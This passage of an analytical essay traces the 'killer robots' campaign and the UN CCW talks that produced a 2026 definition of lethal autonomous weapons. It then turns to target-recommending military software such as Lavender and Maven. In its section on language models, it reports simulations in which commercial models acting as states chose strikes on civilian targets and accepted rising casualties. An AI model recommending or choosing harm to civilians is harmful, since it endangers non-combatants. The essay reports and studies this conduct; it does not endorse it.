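Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, accused the campaign in 2013 of using the name "killer robots" as a scare tactic. Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that good campaigns choose names that mean something to people outside legal and military circles, and keep the details for their reports. She also thought the organisations were expressing a concern the public already had. Her experiments, in which the label hardly changed anyone's opinion, support her against the charge of scaremongering. They didn't test whether the name also gets more people to read an article.

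Walsh still uses the phrase, although he thinks films about simple armed drones, such as *Eye in the Sky* (2015), come closest to the truth. He thinks conscious humanoid robots with evil intentions are at least many decades away. Yet he ends his article by telling Australians to contact their political representatives if they want to avoid "this Hollywood future", so he evidently finds the picture useful even though he argues that it is wrong.

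Rosert and Sauer argue, however, that the name can also hurt the campaign because it makes the weapons sound like science fiction. Opponents of a treaty can then say that the weapons do not exist and that talks about them are premature. Bode and Huelss, who study how the use of weapons changes international norms, also argue that the futuristic framing presents autonomous weapons as a future problem that may never arise. Reynolds (2023) contrasts stories about intelligent machines at war with "mundane" military AI that processes data and supports decisions. His example is the software company Palantir, which said its products were informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

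A similar delay occurred in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed blinding lasers as one of several "future weapons". The subject seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burned many people. Rosert and Sauer point out that the issue made more progress when governments took it up separately in the 1980s, after some types of these lasers had appeared on the battlefield.

### Landmines, lasers and a weapon without a shape

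Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with the efforts that led to bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Sauer is a member of Sharkey's committee, and both want a treaty. They complain that the campaigners applied a strategy that had worked for objects to something that is not really an object.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons (as of 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
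| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None that sets them apart |
| Main legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Protection of civilians from indiscriminate weapons | Human control, which is not yet binding law |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Result | Ban within the CCW | Ban outside the CCW | Talks without a mandate to negotiate |

Opponents of landmines had figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost their legs. They could also show that mines kept farmers off their land for years after a war. People could easily recognise a landmine and understand what was wrong with it. The campaign against autonomous weapons had no such photographs, because a missile that chooses its own target leaves the same wounds as one that a soldier aims. Newspapers still needed pictures, which may be one reason they so often used the Terminator.

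Autonomy is also hard to photograph because it is something a machine does. The same drone might wait for an officer's approval in the morning and, after someone changes a setting, attack without it in the afternoon, looking identical both times. Almost any weapon system could soon have this function to some degree, according to Rosert and Sauer, so campaigners cannot easily separate a bad category of weapons from a good one, as they could with mines. The word "robot" made autonomy look like a kind of machine, although the software and how people used it mattered most.

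The legal argument had a similar weakness. Campaigners had persuaded governments to ban landmines by arguing that mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and they made the same case against autonomous weapons. But software, unlike a mine, gets better at making such distinctions. A phone can now find Sharkey's cow, although recognising that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender is much harder. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended putting more weight on human dignity, which a machine would violate by deciding to kill someone even if it chose the right person. They also recommended that the campaign ask for a rule requiring human control and focus less on banning a category of weapons.

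Both changes would suit software better than the original strategy did. A requirement of human control can apply to any system involved in a decision to use force, without first agreeing on what a killer robot looks like. But Rosert and Sauer were writing about weapons, and did not propose extending the requirement to programs that only give advice.

Their comparison shows that the old strategy fitted badly but not how much this mattered, since, as they acknowledge, three cases do not reveal the relative importance of each part of a strategy. By 2020 only 30 CCW members supported a ban, and no influential government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines. A campaign with a better name and a better legal argument might have met the same resistance from states that wanted the weapons.

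### Too many voices, or too hard a definition

Solovyeva and Hynek are less sympathetic to the campaign and put more of the blame on popular culture. They argue that the campaign hurt its own cause by making people too afraid of autonomous weapons, which they call "over-securitization". This happened partly because scientists, companies, officials and journalists all began to speak for the campaign, and it lost control of its message. Campaigners and their allies also tied autonomous weapons to as many other fears as they could, including weapons of mass destruction, biased algorithms and an AI that turns on its makers, and journalists added the Terminator to the list.

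This led to confusion over basic facts. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the coalition, wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, while another group said on its website that weapons able to choose and kill humans were "already here". Some critics described the weapons as controlled by AI, but the Red Cross said they did not necessarily use AI.

Officials who opposed a ban took advantage of this. Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, said in 2020 that activists used "Skynet" imagery to stir up emotion. If that was what they meant by killer robots, he asked, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" This was slightly unfair, because the campaigners had repeatedly told people to forget the Terminator, as Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge. Russell had asked journalists to stop using the picture and admitted he had "failed miserably".

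The argument about too many voices is not convincing by itself. More than a thousand organisations joined the campaign against landmines, and it won a treaty within about five years. Solovyeva and Hynek would answer that a landmine is easy to define, and that having many organisations involved does harm only when the weapon is complicated and the public has seen it in films. But then the complexity may explain most of the trouble, and experts disagree about definitions even when nobody mentions a film.

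The Harpy is an Israeli drone that can circle for hours, find an enemy radar and dive into it. Rosert and Sauer count it as a fully autonomous weapon already in service. Solovyeva and Hynek do not count it as an autonomous weapon, because it attacks radars instead of people and follows a script humans set in advance. All four authors know the technology well, and their disagreement does not come from the Terminator.

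### Digital dehumanisation

In the early 2020s, the campaign began to use much broader language. It spoke of "digital dehumanisation", meaning that computers reduce people to data, which others then use to make decisions that harm them. The term covers both a benefits office that cuts off a claimant because software has flagged her as a likely fraud and a weapon that attacks a man because his shape and movements match a target profile.

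Stop Killer Robots now introduces its cause with smart homes, targeted advertising, automated passport gates and facial recognition, so readers encounter a good deal of AI without a body before any weapon. It places killer robots "at the most extreme end" of the same trend. Its *Spread the word* invites people working against "creeping automation in society" to send in their stories.

This language had been developing since at least 2020, when the campaign called a ban on killer robots "a feminist issue" and its supporters warned that weapons with biased software would misjudge people by sex, race or disability. Solovyeva and Hynek see such links as a loss of focus. They may be right about the effect on diplomats, who have to agree on a text. But the term "digital dehumanisation" describes the problem more accurately than the comparison with landmines did, because it concerns what a computer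 does with information about a person, whether or not the computer controls a weapon. It is also close to the argument from dignity that Rosert and Sauer had recommended.

The campaign's language changed much more than its demand. It says autonomy in technology needs regulation, but the reason it gives is that governments and companies are developing weapons that automate the decision to use force. It still wants a treaty on those weapons, and its definition excludes software that recommends targets to officers.

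The campaign did change the rules it wanted for weapons. In 2019 it added a positive duty to keep humans in control to its call for a ban. By 2021 it had largely dropped the word "fully" from "fully autonomous weapons" and moved to a definition based on sensors. It also began to call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The idea of dehumanisation helps to justify this last demand, because it explains why attacking a person on the basis of sensor data is worse than attacking a radar.

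Campaigners have practical reasons to lobby only on weapons. A coalition that lobbies arms-control diplomats has little influence over benefits offices or passport gates, which fall under national laws and different ministries. So although the campaign shares the concern of people who join because they object to facial recognition, it asks them to write to their governments about a weapons treaty.

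## How UN talks turned the worry into the definition of a weapon

The campaigners' case ended up at the CCW, a framework agreement with five protocols. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. When a new weapon causes concern, the parties can add a protocol on it without reopening the others. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal.

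### From human rights to arms control

Heyns, the UN human rights expert who had called for a halt to work on "lethal autonomous robots", also reported to the General Assembly on armed drones. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, used that report to press governments to move the discussion from the Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee. She recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that she felt it "clearly belonged" there. Sixteen countries in the disarmament committee supported talks in the CCW.

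Kane gives two reasons for the choice. The parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons to the existing five, and the consensus rule meant no state would have to accept a decision it opposed. Governments that wanted to keep their options open would have liked that rule whatever the new weapon looked like.

The move mattered for software because arms-control diplomats started from a weapon. Human rights lawyers would probably have started from a death and looked for everyone responsible, including people who relied on a computer program to pick out the victim. In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", dropping Heyns's word "robots" but keeping "lethal".

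### Ten years without a mandate to negotiate

The first expert meeting, in May 2014, lasted four days, and few of the governments there had a policy on the subject. At the third, in April 2016, 94 states took part and 14 wanted a ban. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". Participants generally agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although the Harpy already was one by some definitions.

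At the end of 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them. They had to cancel its first session because some states had not paid their dues. According to Kane, Brazil was apparently the main culprit, having paid nothing since 2010.

When the group finally met in November 2017, Israel argued that the weapons' "futuristic nature" called for a careful, incremental approach. The United States and Britain said it was too early for a ban. France and Germany also thought a ban was premature because the weapons did not exist, and they proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct. Critics found this argument unconvincing, since the CCW had banned blinding lasers before anyone had fully developed them.

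If the picture of rogue robots slowed the talks, it most plausibly did so through these arguments, by making the weapons seem remote. Governments' later positions suggest how much that mattered to them. By 2025, France and Germany had joined the states ready to negotiate. The United States still opposed a mandate for a binding treaty in November 2026. By then, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, countries were already using weapons that could select and attack targets themselves, so remoteness cannot have been the main objection, at least for the Americans.

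In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of them legally binding. They affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. They also agreed that policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human, so they had evidently noticed the problem with the robot picture seven years before they agreed on a definition.

Supporters of a treaty hoped the Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, would issue a negotiating mandate, but it did not. The conference kept the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) going, with two more weeks of meetings, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

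The group made some progress in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), it agreed that states must follow the laws of war throughout a weapon's life cycle and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with them. It also agreed that states should limit the kinds of target a system can attack and how long it can operate.

That November the parties gave the group until 2026 to agree on what an instrument might contain, "without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so states that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could work on the same draft. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls the mandate "weak and without ambition", and it was weak, but it did require the group to produce a written text.

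### The agreement of 4 September 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, wrote a draft that diplomats called the rolling text, and he kept revising it as governments commented. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from it. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, of which 66 were parties to the CCW.

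On the Thursday of the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the Chair circulated a version without the paragraph on manufacturing. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. France reminded everyone that the text was not a treaty.

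On Friday evening the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus that night. Türkiye agreed on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. A week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

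### The definition, clause by clause

The group calls paragraph 25 of its report a working characterisation, because negotiators may still change it. The December 2025 wording below comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, quotes the final wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

| Part of the definition | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
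|---|---|---|
| The object | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| What it can do | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Deadly effect | Only in the term "lethal" and in a separate note | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
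| The human's part | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Sari explains that under the December wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair said that "operating together" had the same meaning while avoiding terms that delegations understood differently.

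Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and any of several weapons may attack it. These roles can change during a battle, so under the new wording it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the autonomous weapon. Equipment that is not a weapon could count as part of one because it *might* feed information into an attack. States might then have to review that equipment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. Sari is unsure whether the diplomats intended this.

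Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a system was designed for or mainly did. In a formal sitting shortly before the adoption, the Chair recorded that the group had considered these proposals and not adopted them. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". A drone that can attack without approval would therefore meet the definition even if its operators always keep the approval setting switched on.

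For much of 2025 the draft used only the words "select and engage". A few delegations wanted "identify" back in, but Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that they did not all mean the same thing by it. Some meant drawing up a target profile, a description of what to attack, such as "a tank of this type". Others meant recognising something on the battlefield that matches a profile.

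The word "identify" could have excluded many autonomous weapons from the definition. People usually write the target profile and load it into the weapon. If identifying a target meant writing that profile, a drone that hunted for tanks on its own would not count, because a person had told it what a tank looks like. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned of this problem and proposed keeping the word but explaining it in a separate note. The December draft did roughly that, including "identify" and adding that a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

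The phrase "specific group of targets" in the final text complicates the definition further. The Chair explained that it refers to targets that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. This implies that a weapon sent against a formation that officers have already picked out may fall outside the definition. By contrast, he said, letting a system decide what to attack within a category of targets does not exclude it from the definition.

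Governments had argued for a decade over the word "lethal". The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and several others wanted to keep it because the group's mandate contained it. Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and many others pointed out that the laws of war do not distinguish between weapons by whether they kill, so a system that blinds people or destroys a power station can also be unlawful. Varella suspects that some supporters of the word wanted to prolong the talks or limit the instrument to very few weapons.

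Both sides gained from the compromise. The word stayed, and the final text moved loss of life into the main sentence, but the Chair recorded that any system with the capability counts when forces use it. A weapon would still meet the definition if an attack with it killed nobody.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. The test in the December draft was whether an operator intervened in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The final text refers more loosely to intervention by someone "operating the system", and lawyers could argue about whether an officer who approves a list of targets at a distant headquarters counts as operating it.

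### Three systems put through the definition

The table shows how the September 2026 text applies to a loitering munition (a circling attack drone like the Harpy), a program that recommends targets to an officer, and a software agent that attacks computer networks.

| Condition | Loitering munition | Targeting software with a human approver | Network-attacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a weapon | Yes | Not by itself | Disputed |
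| Identifies, selects and engages a target | Yes | Recommends targets but does not engage them | Arguably |
| Can cause loss of life | Yes | Only through a separate weapon | In some cases |
| Works without human intervention | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Within the definition?** | **Yes** | **No, if it stays separate from the weapon** | **Usually no** |

Suppose an officer programs a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars and launches it over a valley. It detects three radars, selects one and dives into it, killing the crew. The officer chose only the category of target, and nobody approved that particular attack, so the munition meets every condition.

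This example also bears on the disagreement about the Harpy. Solovyeva and Hynek did not count it because it targets radars and follows a preset script. Under the Chair's reading, neither reason would exclude it, provided that it can kill people near a radar. The diplomats sided with Rosert and Sauer, who had counted it.

In the second case, a program analyses images and phone records and recommends a building as a target, an officer approves the strike, and a pilot carries it out. The program falls outside the definition because it contains no weapon, does not engage the target, and needs a human to approve the strike it recommends. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reached the same conclusion about an earlier version of the definition.

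The same program could fall inside the definition if engineers connected it directly to armed drones. The program and the drones might then count as a combination "operating together". The combination would also be capable of attacking without a human if someone could switch off the approval step.

The four conditions contain no minimum standard for human intervention, so an officer's hurried approval of a recommendation could be enough to keep the system outside the definition. The December draft's call for states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer too readily, applied only to weapons that met the definition. Yet an officer who approves a computer's recommendations all day is at least as exposed to that bias as someone using one of those weapons.

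A harder case combines the two systems. Software draws up a list of people, an officer approves it, and a drone finds and kills them without further approval. The drone looks like an autonomous weapon, but the officer's side could argue that it falls outside the definition because the people on the list are a "specific group of targets" that personnel chose themselves. That argument may depend on whether an officer who approves the software's list has chosen the targets.

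The third system is an agent that an army orders to disable an enemy's railway network. It scans for exposed computers, chooses the weakest and breaks into them, with no human approving or supervising the attack as it happens. It arguably identifies, selects and engages targets. But lawyers disagree about whether code can be a weapon, and most such attacks kill nobody. An agent that only stole files or wiped payroll records would not meet the condition on loss of life.

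An agent that tampered with railway signals could cause a fatal crash. A government that accepted code as a weapon could then apply the definition to the agent, because none of the four conditions requires a physical body. If a criminal gang used the same agent in peacetime, the CCW would not apply, since it deals with armed conflict.

### What governments wanted in November 2026

The expert group had recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference chose a middle course between starting treaty negotiations and continuing to talk, and told the group to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028.

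The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a legally binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to Jurist. China, which had joined the Americans and Russians in keeping "lethal" in the text, had asked in September only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward".

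The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. It had been fairly happy with the definition. Its working paper on the July draft called the definition "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing it (ICRC, 2026). But the ICRC wanted the provisions after the definition to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Neither change would extend the draft to software that only recommends targets.

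### The forum's part and the picture's part

A CCW group with a mandate on autonomous weapons would have had to distinguish them from other weapons and from equipment that is not a weapon, regardless of films about robots or what campaigners called the weapons. The CCW's parties also defined laser weapons, which had no equivalent of the Terminator.

The wording also resembles US military definitions. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to a 2012 Pentagon directive on weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". American officials had written down the central idea before the UN talks began. The phrase "a combination of one or more weapons" also appears in the standard US military definition of a weapons system, reproduced in NIST's *Weapons System*. That may be a coincidence, but it shows that the phrase is ordinary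 military language.

The group's original subject, technologies "in the area of" autonomous weapons, was broad enough that some people thought it already included software for recommending targets. SIPRI's researchers explain why governments might still leave it out, for reasons that don't depend on films about robots. States had taken years to agree even on an informal description of the weapons, and adding decision-support software could have taken the group "back to square one". Many governments may also have seen a narrow subject as an advantage.

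The General Assembly offers a rough comparison because many of the same governments sit there, but it can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. Kane predicted in 2018 that opponents of a treaty would resist moving the issue there because they would lose control of it. In 2026, Russia still called discussion in other forums counterproductive. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In October 2024, its disarmament committee adopted a second, asking for consultations open to the Assembly's wider membership.

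That year the committee also adopted a separate resolution on responsible military AI, a broader subject than weapons. Its members came from countries where people had seen the same films, yet they could take up software without first agreeing on what counts as a weapon. This supports the view that the forum's limits explain much of the CCW's narrow focus. The comparison is imperfect because the committee acted a decade after the Geneva talks began, when software for choosing targets was already in the news, and because a resolution commits governments to much less than a treaty does.

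The picture of rogue robots more plausibly explains why autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda before other military software. Kane, who disliked the term "killer robots" and its "Terminator" associations, recalls that the media often used it as the subject became prominent in 2015. An armed robot was also clearly a matter for disarmament officials, whereas a program that ranked suspects might have gone to a human rights body or not been taken up at all.

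The picture of rogue robots may also have helped put the word "lethal" into the definition. An arms-control forum doesn't need the word, since the CCW banned blinding lasers, which don't kill. "Lethal" appeared in Heyns's phrase "lethal autonomous robots" and entered the mandate a few months later, and it fits the popular idea of a robot that kills. It may equally have come from military usage, and the states that defended it for a decade had their own reasons for wanting a narrow text. Whatever its origin, the word helps exclude a software agent that shuts down a country's banks without killing anyone.

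## Military software that the weapon definition leaves out

Programs that recommend targets to officers are the best evidence that the image of killer robots drew attention away from software. Armed forces already use these programs in war, and they can contribute to as many deaths as an autonomous weapon. Yet the CCW's definition leaves them out if they are separate from the weapon and a human approves the strike.

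Military decision-support systems are older than the policy debate. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first ones to the 1970s, when programmers built them from long decision trees. Developers now train such systems on large amounts of data, which makes them more capable but makes it harder for officers to know why a system recommended something.

### From raw data to an approved target

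The details differ between armies and are often secret, but the process usually has five steps:

1. Drones, satellites, radars and phone intercepts collect far more material than analysts could ever go through.
2. Separate models make it searchable. One finds vehicles in video, another transcribes and translates calls, and another matches faces.
3. The system links the results to a particular person or building and scores how closely it fits the pattern of a target.
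4. It puts the highest scores on a list, sometimes with coordinates.
5. An officer approves or rejects each target, and the coordinates of the approved ones go to a pilot, a gun crew or a drone.

A mistake early in the process can be hard to spot later. Wood and colleagues point out that software that wasn't trained on the local dialect may flag a harmless expression in a phone call as suspicious. By the time the case reaches an officer, that flag may have contributed to a high score beside someone's name.

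The officer could go back to the recording, but several things discourage it. People tend to trust computers too readily and to prefer action to inaction, and the way a screen presents a recommendation affects how they judge it. Time pressure makes this worse, because the software can produce targets faster than a careful person can check them, and an officer who stops to check looks like the cause of the delay.

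Wood and colleagues think targeting software lets people offload the decision about who might live or die, even when a human formally makes it. They think autonomous weapons mostly do not raise this problem, and that the main worry with many of them is whether they work reliably.

Telling officers to be more careful may not help much, because they can hardly question a score if the software wasn't designed to show where it came from. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), published by ARI, an American group that lobbies for AI regulation, argues that unreliable and opaque systems are a design problem, and that the conditions for proper oversight are "largely fixed" once an army has a system in the field. It recommends that the Pentagon certify systems before awarding contracts.

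### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-documented case is Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. According to Wood and colleagues, it used phone call patterns, messaging data, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flagged the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A second system, the Gospel, searched drone footage, intercepted messages and surveillance data for buildings, tunnels and other structures.

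Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers for an article that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

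At an error rate of 10 percent, a list of 37,000 names would wrongly include about 3,700 people. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could review the list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, which is too little time for anyone to investigate 37,000 people.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Israel also says a human must approve any lethal or destructive action. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has compared the software to a glorified Excel sheet.

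In both accounts, a human approved the targets, but they differ over how much work the approval involved. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. If Abraham's officers are right, Israel could have met the formal requirement of human approval 37,000 times with very little human judgment.

Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, goes much further and calls the result a new method of extermination. He argues that the software divides responsibility among programmers, data engineers, officers and politicians, so that none of them is fully responsible for a killing and a government can blame civilian deaths on a computer error. This is a real danger, and it resembles the campaigners' old argument that nobody would answer for a killing by a robot. But Radeljić lists Lavender together with Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and Pegasus, which is phone spyware. Wood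 and colleagues warn against treating all military AI as one thing in this way, because an objection to one system may not apply to another.

### Language models and the strikes on Iran

The US military has moved from software that finds objects in video to software that can also help write military plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) collects public evidence of US military contracts. In May 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company, won a contract to expand the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps with targeting. That November, the AI company Anthropic made its model Claude available for classified work through Palantir and Amazon. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts that covered planning and targeting.

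The United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools to sift through data in seconds. He said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

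A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate does not prove that anyone rushed, since many officers work at once and planners had presumably prepared some of the targets long before. Abraham's article gives one officer's estimate of how long he spent on each name. Without a similar estimate for Iran, the speed of the campaign is weak evidence about the quality of the approvals.

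Drinkall tested what language models might recommend if nobody checked them. He ran 90 simulated crises in which versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 acted as countries and chose their own military actions. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on them per simulation, while Gemini ordered 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian casualties as a crisis went on. His measure of expected deaths rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

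These are ordinary commercial models from 2024 and 2025, with no military training and no officer to stop them, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The differences between the models are more useful than the totals, because an army's choice of model may affect how much harm to civilians is recommended to its officers. No rule on autonomous weapons would require anyone to examine that choice.

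### What the Pentagon's directive leaves out

American rules on autonomous weapons also exclude software that attacks computer networks. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", according to the text reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, shortened this to "cyberspace capabilities" and added an exclusion for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

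Under the directive, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before the Pentagon can formally develop them, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Because of the exclusions, the directive does not require these approvals for an agent that picks its own way through an enemy's computers, or for a program that recommends buildings to bomb.

The missile that hits the building doesn't need the senior review either. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator". If an officer takes a target from the software's list and fires a homing missile at it, the officer has selected the target. So software can largely determine which targets are chosen without any part of the process reaching the three officials.

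The directive's list of exclusions includes cyberspace without explaining why. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) comes closest to giving a reason. It quotes Horowitz, the political scientist who had measured how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons and who by then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy. He told reporters that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department did not think it necessary to add them to the directive "at this time". This was his explanation for keeping the exclusion in 2023, and officials may have had a different reason for writing it in 2012.

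The drafters probably excluded software deliberately, not because they were picturing robots, since the exclusion is explicit. Scharre (2023), who comments on the revised text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, led the group that drafted the original and is the former official who complained about the influence of the Terminator films. The drafters seem to have divided the work between offices, as large bureaucracies do. The division still had the effect that critics describe, because the widely cited rule on autonomy in war applies only to weapons outside cyberspace.

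Excluded software is still covered by the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which staff should use appropriate judgment, avoid unintended bias and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. But these principles are easier to satisfy than a requirement that a named official sign off. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out another gap, unrelated to software. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to the police.

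President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026 in a memorandum on AI and national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and their allies at risk. His argument against loosening the rules was still about weapons. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

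### Critics who call killer robots a distraction

The sociologist Anthony King makes the best-known case that people have been worrying about the wrong kind of military AI. In *AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025), he examines how armed forces have used AI over the past decade, rather than the science-fiction version, and concludes that it will not replace human commanders and soldiers. Armed forces mainly use it in software that helps staff understand a battlefield, plan operations, find targets and attack networks. That software has tied them closely to technology companies.

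King based the book on interviews with people inside the American, British and Israeli military-technology world. Jacobin's review, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, puts the number at 123, while an endorsement of the book puts it at 126. King calls fears of full autonomy misplaced. The review goes further, saying that they "obscured a deeper shift in warfare" and that Skynet and the Terminator served as "convenient distractions".

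King's interviews with insiders are good evidence of what an army does with its software, but they are less reliable on whether humans remain in charge, because insiders have every reason to say so. The interviews establish that the software was important, which is one part of the claim about distraction. They cannot show that diplomats would have dealt with targeting software if nobody had worried about robots, so that part of the claim needs other evidence.

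His dismissal of full autonomy also looks harder to defend than it did in 2025, and people who had spent a decade warning about autonomous weapons had reason to worry. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers after AI identified the targets. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia while beyond their operators' control. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) explains that their makers had trained them to find fuel canisters, which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter.

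Other researchers say that the weapons deserve attention but have had too much of it. Drinkall thinks the debate on lethal autonomy should continue but risks overlooking how language models are entering the systems that guide the use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says "the piece most often missed" is the software that combines intelligence, assigns tasks and keeps track of thousands of drones. It expects this software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detecting a target to attacking it, which would end the distinction between software that gives advice and software that acts as a weapon.

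In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, examines Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its defenders said that better recognition would spare civilians. Suchman replies that recognising someone as an enemy depends on categories that people chose beforehand, often knowing little about those they were watching. If the category is wrong, more accurate recognition does not help, and a bomb can land exactly where an officer aimed it and still kill the wrong person.

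Her argument applies equally to a drone that attacks by itself and to a list of targets on an officer's screen. She is hard to cite for the view that killer robots were a distraction, because she has taken part in the robot debate as well as criticising targeting software. She belongs to Sharkey's International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and in 2016 she told the CCW's expert meeting that machines could not reliably make the judgments needed to tell civilians from fighters.

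### Whether a human decision and existing law are enough

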